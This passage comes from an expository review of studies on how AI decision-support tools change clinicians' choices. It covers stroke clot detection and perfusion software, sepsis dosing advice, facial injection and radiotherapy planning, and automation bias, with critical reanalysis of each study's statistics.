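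Doctors have two ways to reopen the artery. Thrombolysis is an injection of a clot-dissolving drug into a vein, and it works only in the first few hours. In thrombectomy, a specialist uses a catheter to pull the clot out with a small mesh device or suck it out. Some patients have both. Many hospitals can't perform thrombectomy, so they send suitable patients to a specialist centre by ambulance.

Doctors use several scans to choose between these treatments. A plain CT scan shows whether the patient has a bleed, which would make thrombolysis dangerous. A CT angiogram shows the arteries and any large clot. A perfusion scan tracks dye through the brain tissue. Software uses this scan to estimate the volumes of the core, which is already dead, and the penumbra, which is short of blood but may survive if the artery reopens. If a clot affects 209 ml of brain and the core is 130 ml, the penumbra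 is 79 ml.

e-CTA, made by the British company Brainomix, analyses the angiogram. A neural network searches for a clot in the two arteries named above and marks its location. The software also compares the two halves of the brain and colours areas where one side has fewer visible vessels. From this it scores the collaterals, the back-up arteries that can keep tissue alive for a while. It does not look for clots in smaller branches or in the arteries at the back of the brain.

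### The e-CTA reader study

Nagaratnam, Mathieson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, tested how e-CTA affects clinicians' decisions. They recruited 21 clinicians from Britain's National Health Service (NHS): 16 stroke specialists, three geriatricians and two radiologists. Four of the 21 were still in specialist training. Each clinician read angiograms and short invented medical histories for 20 patients with suspected stroke. An expert neuroradiologist with access to later scans and the final diagnosis had determined that ten of the patients had a large vessel occlusion and ten did not.

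In the first session, each clinician saw the software's output for ten randomly chosen patients and only the angiogram for the other ten. At least two weeks later, they read the same scans with the two groups swapped. This is a better design than showing everyone the software second, as ViTAA's study did, because any improvement from practice affects both conditions equally. But nine of the 21 clinicians completed only the first session, so the comparison is not perfectly balanced.

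For each scan, clinicians could answer that there was an occlusion suitable for thrombectomy, that there was none, or that they needed a second opinion.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient had an occlusion** | 169 readings | 161 readings |
| Clinician found it | 135 (80%) | 149 (93%) |
| Clinician missed it | 20 (12%) | 3 (2%) |
| Clinician wanted a second opinion | 14 (8%) | 9 (6%) |
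| **Patient had no occlusion** | 169 readings | 161 readings |
| Clinician correctly ruled it out | 128 (76%) | 146 (91%) |
| Clinician reported one anyway | 13 (8%) | 6 (4%) |
| Clinician wanted a second opinion | 28 (17%) | 9 (6%) |

The main analysis counted every request for a second opinion as a mistake, and by that measure the median clinician's accuracy rose from 85% to 95% with the software. This rule is harsh, since asking a colleague is often the safest response to a difficult scan. It also favours the software, because clinicians asked for help more often without it. When those readings are excluded, 89% of answers were right without the software and 97% with it. The improvement is smaller but still large, although the fall in false alarms is no longer statistically significant.

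Clinicians also became more confident about whether there was an occlusion, with the median rising from 62 to 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. They made fewer errors too, which matters because greater confidence can be dangerous if the number of errors stays the same. The software saved about ten seconds per patient.

Nagaratnam and colleagues argue that the software reduced differences between clinicians. The middle half of the group had accuracies between 65% and 90% without it, and between 90% and 100% with it, so the weaker readers caught up. Two clinicians who are both nearly always right must also nearly always agree, although the paper does not report pairwise agreement. Individual clinicians' changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 44.

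The study has two other weaknesses. Three of its authors worked for Brainomix, and one of them wrote the medical histories. The study also doesn't report how often the software was wrong about these 20 patients, so it can't show whether clinicians would have rejected bad advice.

### More clots found, or a lower threshold?

The clinicians also chose a treatment for each patient, and could select one or two options.

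| Recommended treatment | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombectomy | 20% | 26% |
| Thrombectomy only after more imaging | 33% | 33% |
| Thrombolysis | 36% | 38% |
| Thrombolysis only after more imaging | 17% | 21% |

Nagaratnam and colleagues conclude that clinicians were more likely to recommend treatment with the software, but they report no statistical test. A simple test that treats every reading as independent suggests chance alone would produce a thrombectomy gap at least as large as the one between 20% and 26% about 7% of the time. The two-point difference in thrombolysis could easily be due to chance.

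We can't judge whether the shift was an improvement without knowing how many patients should have had each treatment. The caption of the paper's treatment table mentions ground-truth rates, but the table doesn't contain any. For thrombectomy, the nearest substitute is the share of patients with an occlusion, which was 50%. The rate of thrombectomy recommendations rose from 20% to 26%, closer to that share. But if we add the recommendations that depended on more imaging, and assume that nobody ticked both thrombectomy options for the same patient, the total rose from 53% to 59%, further from it. Thrombolysis has no such substitute, because it can also help patients whose clots are in smaller arteries.

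Software can raise the treatment rate by helping clinicians find more real occlusions or by making them willing to treat on weaker evidence. For detection, the study clearly supports the first explanation. A lower threshold alone would have increased false alarms as well as correct detections, but false alarms fell from 8% to 4%. Counting only firm reports of an occlusion, d′, the signal detection measure of how well clinicians distinguish scans with and without an occlusion, rose from about 2.3 to 3.2. The threshold, c, changed little, from about 0.3 to 0.2.

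The software's effect on treatment decisions is less clear. Correctly detected occlusions rose from 40% to 46% of all readings, and firm recommendations for thrombectomy also rose by six percentage points. The extra detections could explain that whole rise only if clinicians firmly recommended thrombectomy for every one of them. Without the software, clinicians made one firm recommendation for every two occlusions they found. At that rate, the extra detections would add only three points to the recommendations.

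The other three points may come from clinicians who would have found the clot anyway but felt surer about removing it once the software had marked it. Median confidence in treatment decisions rose from 48 to 57. This doesn't necessarily mean clinicians treated on weaker evidence, because a second reading that agrees with their own is a reason to be more certain. To distinguish between these explanations, Nagaratnam and colleagues would need to report treatment choices separately for the ten patients with occlusions and the ten without.

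### Perfusion maps and agreement between specialists

After finding a clot, doctors may still be unsure whether to remove it, especially many hours after the stroke began. The CULVO study, *Clinical uncertainty in large vessel occlusion ischemic stroke* (Diestro, Fahed and colleagues, 2025), tested whether automated perfusion maps help with that decision. It used RAPID, software that calculates the volumes of the core and the penumbra.

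The researchers chose 30 patients from a Toronto hospital who had a scan 6 to 24 hours after their stroke. All had a confirmed large vessel occlusion and some penumbra left to save. Ten had a core below 50 ml, ten between 50 and 100 ml, and ten above 100 ml. The 29 participants were Canadian stroke neurologists and specialists who perform thrombectomy, and seven were trained in both roles.

Each participant said whether they would recommend thrombectomy in 60 cases, shown in random order. The cases came from 30 patients, each shown once with the perfusion maps and once without. Diestro and colleagues did not tell participants that patients were repeated, and disabled the survey's back button so that nobody could check an earlier answer. They ran a second round at least three weeks later to measure how consistent each specialist was.

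The specialists recommended thrombectomy in 513 of 870 decisions (59.0%) without the maps and 503 (57.8%) with them. The totals were similar, but 21.4% of the decisions changed, 98 away from thrombectomy and 88 towards it. In ViTAA's study, by contrast, most of the changes were towards repair.

Diestro and colleagues suggest plausible reasons for both kinds of change. A map can reveal a large core that is hard to see on a plain scan, or overstate the core, an error called a "ghost core". It can also show living tissue around an area that looks dead.

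But some of these decisions would probably have changed anyway. When specialists judged the same patients with the same scans in the second round, the typical specialist agreed with their own earlier answers at a Gwet's AC1 of between 0.61 and 0.80. At these treatment rates, a specialist with that level of agreement would have reversed roughly 10% to 20% of their decisions. The comparison is inexact because the repeat came weeks later and two relevant trials appeared during the study. Still, the maps may have caused far fewer changes than the headline figure of one in five.

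Agreement between specialists rose slightly, from an AC1 of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.65) without the maps to 0.55 (0.43 to 0.68) with them, or from about 74% to 77% pairwise agreement. Diestro and colleagues conclude that the maps do not significantly affect reliability. The results rule out a dramatic improvement, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest one. Checking whether the intervals overlap is also a crude way to compare two sets of decisions by the same people about the same patients.

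Agreement increased most for patients with a core above 100 ml, where AC1 rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in the first round. In the second round it rose only from 0.44 to 0.55, and with ten patients both increases could be chance. Greater agreement about these patients could be harmful if it meant withholding thrombectomy. The protocol cites pooled trial results in which patients with large cores were 2.34 times as likely to regain independence if they had thrombectomy as well as medical treatment.

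Perfusion maps can also create differences in treatment between hospitals. If guidelines require a map before late thrombectomy, a patient may not get the procedure because the nearest hospital doesn't have the software. Diestro and colleagues raise this concern about smaller centres and poorer countries. Their survey included only specialists who already had access to perfusion scans, so it could not measure the effect.

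### Treatment rates in real hospitals

The largest study of stroke software in use is *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, 2025), which used national audit records of 452,952 stroke patients from 2019 to 2023. It compared 26 hospitals that introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke, the package that includes e-CTA, with the other English hospitals that admit stroke patients.

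| | Thrombectomy rate before | Thrombectomy rate after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hospitals that introduced the software | 2.3% | 4.6% | 100% |
| Other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | 62.5% |

Wilkinson (2025) reported the study under the headline *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients*. The rate did double, but the software doesn't account for the whole increase, because thrombectomy was becoming more common everywhere. The 26 hospitals would have reached about 3.7% with the same relative rise as the others, or 3.3% with the same absolute rise. The software therefore added at most about 0.9 to 1.3 thrombectomies per 100 stroke patients, assuming that the two groups of hospitals didn't otherwise differ.

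That assumption is doubtful because the hospitals were not randomised, and those that took up the software early already performed more thrombectomies. Six of the 26 were comprehensive stroke centres, and they may have been expanding their services for other reasons. The study's odds ratio for the extra increase was 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43), which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out these differences as the cause.

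A separate analysis covered 71,017 patients within the 26 hospitals. The 15,377 whose scans were reviewed with the software were 57% more likely to have thrombectomy. They were also more likely to have a good outcome when they left hospital, with no increase in deaths in hospital, according to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025). These comparisons are weaker evidence than the comparison between hospitals, because doctors may be more likely to use the software when they already suspect a large clot or when the patient seems fit enough to treat.

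The software may also have raised treatment rates by saving time. At hospitals that had to transfer patients for thrombectomy, its use was associated with a 64-minute reduction in the time between arrival and departure. A patient who reaches the specialist centre an hour earlier has more brain tissue that can still be saved. More patients could therefore qualify for treatment even if doctors found no extra clots and kept the same threshold for treating.

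Other services also report faster treatment. In a Swedish region, the median time from the first scan to the start of thrombectomy fell from 47 to 35 minutes, according to *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*. That study included only the 970 patients who had the procedure, so it can't show whether the treatment rate changed. A US centre performed 84 thrombectomies in the two years before it introduced a similar product, Viz LVO, and 138 in the two years after (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*). Without the number of patients who did not have thrombectomy, we can't tell how much of that increase came from treating a larger share of patients.

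Simple before-and-after studies are also vulnerable to anything else that changes at the same time. The hospital in *Artificial intelligence-based decision support software to improve the efficacy of acute stroke* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) introduced Brainomix's software on 1 March 2020, just as the Covid-19 pandemic began to disrupt hospitals across Britain.

None of this shows that hospitals became more alike. In the English study, the gap between the two groups widened from 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points. This would be expected if a useful tool reached some hospitals before others, and the gap may have narrowed since NHS England extended such tools to every stroke centre in summer 2024. But software can't remove every cause of variation. Thrombolysis rates in England and Wales ranged from 1% to 28% between hospitals in 2021/22, and *A machine learning study of the effect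 of thrombolysis on outcome* attributes low and uneven use partly to how hospitals organise care and partly to clinicians' attitudes.

### Why extra clot removals are easier to judge

When ViTAA's maps led surgeons to recommend more repairs, nobody could check whether those aneurysms would have ruptured. An occlusion is much easier to verify, because a neuroradiologist can review the angiogram along with later scans, and the specialist performing thrombectomy injects dye into the artery to see whether it is blocked before trying to remove a clot. A false alarm is therefore more likely to cause an unnecessary ambulance journey than an unnecessary clot removal.

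Those journeys could still be common. *CATalyze-AI* describes a protocol that encouraged neurologists to transfer patients when software found a probable occlusion on a plain CT scan and the neurologist judged that thrombectomy might help. The software's reported sensitivity on these scans is 87.2%, and its specificity is 87.7%. Among 1,000 patients with suspected stroke, of whom 200 had a large vessel occlusion, it would flag about 174 of the 200 with an occlusion and about 98 of the 800 without one. More than a third of its warnings would be false, so the neurologist's judgement would matter a great deal.

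The evidence for thrombectomy is also much stronger than the evidence for early repair of small aneurysms. Trials of early repair found no overall survival benefit, whereas five randomised trials published in 2015 showed that thrombectomy within six hours helps patients with large clots at the front of the brain. Diestro and colleagues estimate that thrombectomy reduces the share of suitable patients who can't live independently from 70–90% to 50–70%, or by about 20 percentage points. If the extra patients in England benefited that much, 0.9 to 1.3 more thrombectomies per 100 stroke patients would leave roughly two more in every 1,000 living independently. England also had room to increase its rate, which The Independent reported was still below the European average.

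This argument is strongest for patients like those in the trials. All 30 patients in CULVO had a confirmed occlusion, but two specialists chosen at random would have disagreed about thrombectomy for roughly one patient in four. Marking the clot more clearly would not resolve that disagreement, because the specialists already knew it was there. Nagaratnam and colleagues suggest extending e-CTA to clots in smaller arteries and at the back of the brain. The first successful trials mostly covered easily reached clots, so they could not show whether patients would benefit if doctors removed more of the clots e-CTA would add.

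## Studies that measured the spread between clinicians directly

CULVO compared agreement among specialists with and without software, but most of the aneurysm and stroke studies reported only totals or accuracy. Researchers in other fields have measured how much clinicians differ over the same patient, with mixed results. Software made dermatologists' plans more alike, while some advice in intensive care made doctors' doses vary more.

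### Drug doses for sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall so low that organs fail. Intensive care doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient.

The earliest of these experiments comes from Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They showed 86 intensive care doctors the records of real patients on a computer and asked them to set doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. There were 24 patients in all. Each doctor judged 16, of which the first four were practice, and worked under all four of these conditions:

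- With no advice, doctors saw only the patient's data.
- With peer advice, they also saw a graph of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients.
- With AI advice, they saw two doses suggested by the AI Clinician, a program that had learned from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston hospitals.
- With AI advice and an explanation, they saw the same two doses and the five measurements that counted most in how the program had classified the patient.

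Different doctors judged the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare doses without asking anyone to judge a patient twice. Doctors with AI advice gave fluid doses that differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 90 ml per hour. The difference was 85 ml per hour when the AI advice included an explanation and 70 ml per hour with peer advice. These figures ignore direction, so some difference would appear even if advice had no effect. The difference was statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for peer advice, and adding an explanation had no detectable effect.

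Prescriptions varied more from doctor to doctor when the advised dose was higher than the average dose of doctors without advice, and less when it was lower. The pattern was similar for peer advice and both kinds of AI advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that decision support could have a mixed effect on variation in practice. Their graph shows the pattern in arbitrary units, so it is hard to say how large the effect was.

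### How partial adoption widens the spread

Advice can widen the spread between doctors if only some of them follow it. Suppose five doctors would give a patient 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 ml of fluid per hour. The table shows their doses under different advice. In the second and fourth rows, the doctors who started at 100 and 140 adopt the advice completely and the others ignore it.

| Advice | Who follows | Final doses (ml per hour) | Average | Standard deviation |
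|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 | 100 | 32 |
| 300 ml | Two doctors, completely | 60, 80, 300, 120, 300 | 172 | 119 |
| 300 ml | All five, half way | 180, 190, 200, 210, 220 | 200 | 16 |
| 60 ml | Two doctors, completely | 60, 80, 60, 120, 60 | 76 | 26 |

The spread in doses nearly quadruples when two doctors follow the advice to give 300 ml, and halves when every doctor moves halfway towards it. If 300 ml is the right dose, the doctors are closer to it on average than before, even when only two follow the advice.

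A formula gives the general rule. Let p be the share of doctors who adopt the advice completely, and assume that their original doses were typical of the group. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Then

new variance = (1 − p) × old variance + p(1 − p) × (advice − average dose)²

The first term shrinks as more doctors follow the advice, because they all now give the same dose. The second term is the gap that opens between followers and everyone else. It is largest when half of the doctors follow, and it grows with the square of the distance between the advice and current practice. The spread widens whenever

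distance of the advice from the average dose > old standard deviation / √(1 − p)

If a quarter of doctors follow a tool's advice, the advice widens the spread in doctors' decisions when it is more than about 1.2 standard deviations from their average. If nine in ten follow it, the threshold rises to 3.2. A tool will therefore tend to make doctors more alike if it recommends something close to what most of them already do, even if few use it. If it recommends something new, it will tend to divide them until nearly everyone accepts it.

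The formula doesn't depend on whether the advice is high or low, so it doesn't explain by itself why high advice widened the spread in the experiment and low advice narrowed it. One likely reason is that doses can't fall below zero. If the average dose is 100 ml, low advice can be at most 100 ml below it, but high advice can be several hundred above it. The effect also depends on which doctors follow the advice. If most doctors give small doses and a few give very large ones, low advice may bring those few closer to the rest, while high advice may lead others to give very large doses too.

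Another possible explanation is that large doses tend to vary more than small ones. If every doctor doubled the dose, the standard deviation would double too, although the coefficient of variation would stay the same. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each doctor gave only one dose for each patient, so we don't know what a doctor who saw the advice would have prescribed without it.

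Predicting which doctors will follow the AI's advice is also difficult. Doctors' enthusiasm for AI had no significant association with how close their doses were to the AI's. Their experience also had no significant association for fluid doses, and only a very weak one for vasopressor doses. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the advice that came with them.

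### The same decision at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) recorded the doses that 38 doctors chose for simulated patients with sepsis, before and after seeing advice presented as an AI's. Each doctor examined six patients in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, making it reasonable in 152 of the 228 trials and dangerously high or low in the other 76.

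The doctors' first doses varied widely, even though they all had the same information about each patient. After seeing the advice, doctors changed at least one dose in 105 trials (46%). On average, fluid doses changed more after safe advice (80 ml per hour) than after unsafe advice (40 ml per hour), while vasopressor doses changed more after unsafe advice (0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute) than after safe advice (0.01).

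These averages do not show whether many doctors moved a little or a few moved a long way, which would have opposite effects on the spread. The paper's graphs suggest that doctors moved unevenly. Those who moved most towards unsafe advice also tended to ask for a senior colleague's opinion. For at least one patient, the unsafe advice seemed to have little influence on doctors who did not ask for help. This pattern fits partial adoption, but Festor and colleagues do not report whether the overall spread grew or shrank.

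They also asked whether doctors would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe doses, but that figure includes cases where the doctor would have let the dose run and had asked for a senior opinion. No senior doctor reviewed these cases, so 83% is the more cautious figure. At that rate, about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead unless a colleague had stepped in. Stopping a safe dose isn't necessarily an error, because it may not be the best dose and a doctor could reasonably prefer another.

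Other people in the room can also affect whether a doctor follows the tool's advice. Once with each doctor, the nurse used a script to argue against the doctor's decision about an unsafe dose. This persuaded two junior doctors who had meant to stop the dose to let it run.

In a larger and more recent experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six harder cases based on real patient records. For each patient, physicians chose among 14 to 16 plans on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. Without advice, they collectively chose an average of 7.7 different plans per patient.

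When the software recommended a single plan, 26.8% of physicians' decisions matched it, compared with 8.0% without advice. The recommendation was therefore far from common practice, and most decisions still differed from it. Some physicians seem to have moved part of the way towards it. When the advice was poor, the share choosing a plan next to the recommended one on the grid rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although this could be chance (P = 0.09). Physicians often compromised by accepting the advice about fluid and adjusting the vasopressor.

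A rough calculation shows that the advice could have either raised or lowered agreement between physicians. The recommended plan's share of decisions rose by about 19 percentage points. If those decisions came evenly from all the other plans, pairwise agreement would have risen only if two unaided physicians chose the same plan less than about 18% of the time. Above that level, the advice would have reduced agreement. The direction remains uncertain because Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise the number of different plans and the quality of decisions, not pairwise agreement.

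The quality of decisions did not clearly change either. A panel of five specialists had rated every plan beforehand without seeing the AI's output. Physicians chose a top-rated plan 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation and 47.1% without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Always following the recommendation would have produced a top-rated plan only 31.8% of the time, so standardising completely on the software would have made care worse in these cases.

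### Facial injections and agreement without a right answer

The clearest convergence between clinicians comes from cosmetic medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence‐Augmented Morphometric Reporting for Standardized Facial Aesthetic Treatment Planning*, Karakoyun, Kaya and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced dermatologists and three trainees to plan injections from photographs of 76 faces. The dermatologists and trainees chose doses of botulinum toxin, which relaxes muscles, for three areas of each face and volumes of filler for three others. They first worked by eye. Three weeks later they planned treatment for the same faces again, with a report from software that locates 468 points on the face and measures how the two sides differ. The report might state that the left cheek sits lower than the right by a given amount, but it did not recommend a dose.

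The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which for a set of doses is roughly

intraclass correlation = variation between faces / (variation between faces + variation between doctors + random variation)

It is close to 1 when doses depend almost entirely on the face, and close to 0 when they depend on which doctor is looking or on chance.

| | By eye | With the report |
|---|---|---|
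| Intraclass correlation, all six doctors | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Three experts | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Three trainees | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Average distance from the experts' mean | 0.34 | 0.12 |

The intraclass correlation can rise because doctors differ less over each face, or because they vary their treatment more from face to face, which makes the same disagreements relatively smaller. The average distance from the experts' mean fell from 0.34 to 0.12, which suggests that doctors did differ less. But the paper reports this distance in units it otherwise uses for facial measurements, so it is unclear how large the fall is in doses.

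The report gave all the doctors the same measurements and let them choose the dose, so it could not pull some of them towards an unusual dose, as the sepsis advice could. A shared measurement mainly removes disagreement about what the face looks like, which may be why the trainees, who disagreed most at first, gained most.

But the software may not account for the whole change. All six doctors worked by eye first and then with the report, so the second round also benefited from practice on the same 76 faces. A fairer design would have given half of the doctors the report in the first round, as the e-CTA stroke study did with its scans. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much it contributed.

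The finding that doctors changed 71.1% of their plans is even harder to interpret, because Karakoyun and colleagues counted a plan as changed if any one of the six areas differed by at least one unit of toxin or 0.1 ml of filler. A doctor who planned the same face twice without help would probably often meet that threshold. Surgeons in the aneurysm experiment by Pouncey and colleagues sometimes reversed even a choice between two options when they saw the same case again.

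The study also doesn't show whether the plans got better, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had no right answer to compare them with. The photographs came from a research database, so no patient had asked for treatment, and the best dose for many of the faces may have been zero. A real patient might also like a slightly uneven face as it is. The software found marked asymmetry in 58.4% of the faces, using a cut-off that the researchers chose themselves. Pointing this out could have led all six doctors to inject more, but the paper doesn't give the average dose before and after, and the convergence would look the same either way.

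### Radiotherapy doses

Some studies of cancer treatment have tested partial adoption more directly by recording each clinician's decision before and after the advice. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied the choice of radiation dose part way through treatment, when doctors can raise or lower it based on the tumour's response. Nine clinicians judged eight patients with lung cancer, and eight clinicians judged nine patients with liver cancer. Each chose a dose, saw the software's recommendation with its estimates of tumour control and side effects, and then chose again.

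Clinicians adjusted 57% of the lung doses and 47% of the liver doses, nearly always towards the recommendation. Those who started further from it tended to make larger changes, which would narrow the spread if everyone did the same. But two of the nine lung clinicians never changed a dose, while at least one other changed every dose. One of those two wrote that several major trials had found no benefit from higher doses in lung cancer. The same clinician did change some liver doses, including one from 7 to 4 units of radiation per session when the software recommended 4.2. So whether clinicians follow advice depends on their existing beliefs about the treatment as well as their attitude to AI.

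Niraula and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that the software can reduce variation between physicians. The intraclass correlation for a single clinician rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. The confidence intervals were wide enough to allow for anything from no change to a large improvement. Even with the software, only about a fifth of the variation in doses came from differences between patients. Clinicians always decided first without the software, so some of the change may have come from considering the patient a second time.

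About three-quarters of the adjustments for lung cancer raised the dose, and about three-quarters of those for liver cancer lowered it. The software may therefore have shifted doses for both diseases without making them much more consistent. Because the right dose was not known, the researchers could judge the changes only by the software's own estimates of benefit and harm, so the test was circular.

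### Outlining tumours and organs

Advice affects agreement between clinicians much more when they start from it. Before radiotherapy, an oncologist outlines the target and the nearby organs on a scan, and many hospitals now have software that draws the outlines first. An oncologist who changes nothing has adopted the software's outline completely. In the sepsis and radiotherapy dosing studies, by contrast, clinicians who ignored the advice kept their own dose. Starting from a shared draft makes adoption common and nearly complete, and the formula predicts that the spread will shrink under those conditions.

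The evidence fits this prediction. In *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited automatic outlines. They found that the edited outlines differed less between clinicians than manual ones did, especially for organs with clear edges such as the lungs and bladder, but that the benefit was limited where the anatomy is complex. Some studies left only one to four weeks between manual drawing and editing, so clinicians may have remembered the scans. Several also had no agreed reference outline.

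In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand and, two months later, edited outlines drawn by commercial software. A panel of three experts then agreed on a reference outline for each patient. The researchers measured the overlap between outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area or volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their sizes. A score of 1 means the outlines are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap.

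| Outlines compared | Prostate | Rectum | Bladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two oncologists, by hand | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| The two oncologists, editing the software's outline | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| First oncologist and the reference, by hand | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist and the reference, editing | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Second oncologist and the reference, by hand | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
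| Second oncologist and the reference, editing | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Unedited software and the reference | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

For the prostate, the oncologists agreed more with each other but moved further from the reference. The software's outline was worse than either oncologist's manual one, and editing removed only part of the error, so their edited outlines shared some of the same error. For the bladder, where the software was already accurate, the oncologists agreed more without becoming less accurate.

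The losses in accuracy were small and only just statistically significant, and the study included only two oncologists. The reference panel also included two prostate oncologists, and the paper does not say whether they were the same two people. If they were, their manual outlines would resemble the reference, which would make the software look more harmful than it was.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, may explain why the oncologists left errors in place. They also suggest that the oncologists may instead have seen the errors and judged the outlines good enough to treat from. The researchers made a new treatment plan for each set of outlines, and all the plans met the hospital's dose criteria. This seems to support the second explanation, but the researchers appear to have judged each plan against the outline it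 was based on, so a plan could meet the criteria even if the outline missed part of the prostate.

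## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

Automation bias was only one possible reason the oncologists left errors in the prostate outlines. Experiments test for it more directly when the researchers know the advice was wrong.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by operating because a tool overstates the risk of rupture. In an error of omission, a clinician misses something, such as a clot in an artery the software does not search, because the tool did not flag it. Commission errors are easier to study, because researchers can plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people follow it. For omissions, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had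 found unaided.

### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first figure one sees. A surgeon who would have put a patient's risk of rupture at 20% might say 40% after seeing a prediction of 60%, even if the prediction is worthless.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring separately from automation bias. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. One common DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

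The study defined anchoring as any systematic movement towards the AI's figure. It counted automation bias only when an expert's first estimate, made without the AI, was on the correct side of 25% and the final estimate was on the wrong side, as the AI's was. Suppose the true figure is 35%. An expert who first says 50%, sees the AI's 30% and settles on 40% has moved towards the AI without making a mistake. An expert who first says 30%, sees 10% and settles on 20% has moved just as far, but would now wrongly call the sample unsuitable for the test.

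Experts followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), and switched from wrong to right in 29. By that count, the tool did slightly more harm than good. But with the AI's help, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. A tool can improve measurements overall and still cause mistakes near the threshold where the decision changes. The same could happen with aneurysms close to 5.5 cm.

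In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one. Experts switched from right to wrong 19 times in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 19 percentage points without a time limit and 28 with one. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

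A weight of 0.44 is not necessarily a bias. If an expert and an AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best estimate is halfway between them, which is a weight of 0.5. Some of the weight may also not come from the advice, because the AI's figure contains information about the true percentage and would help predict an expert's second estimate even if the expert had never seen it. A group that made both estimates without the AI would have shown how large this effect is and how many of the 38 switches were ordinary inconsistency near the 25% line.

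The 7% figure could also understate over-reliance, because it is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. Experts must have abandoned more than 7% of the correct first estimates that were followed by wrong advice.

### Evidence that clinicians do not collect

Advice can also affect what evidence clinicians see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, analysed the decisions of 223 people recruited online who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time, decided whether to give a drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

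In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer for both |
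|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug (105 participants): patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 participants): patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, participants left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and six or seven of those would have recovered only with the drug.

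Participants' own choices also made the labels look correct. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more of them got the drug. Anyone who looked only at each group's overall recovery rate would have concluded that the AI was right. The useful comparison was between treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. In the second experiment, participants left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to see that such patients did just as well without the drug.

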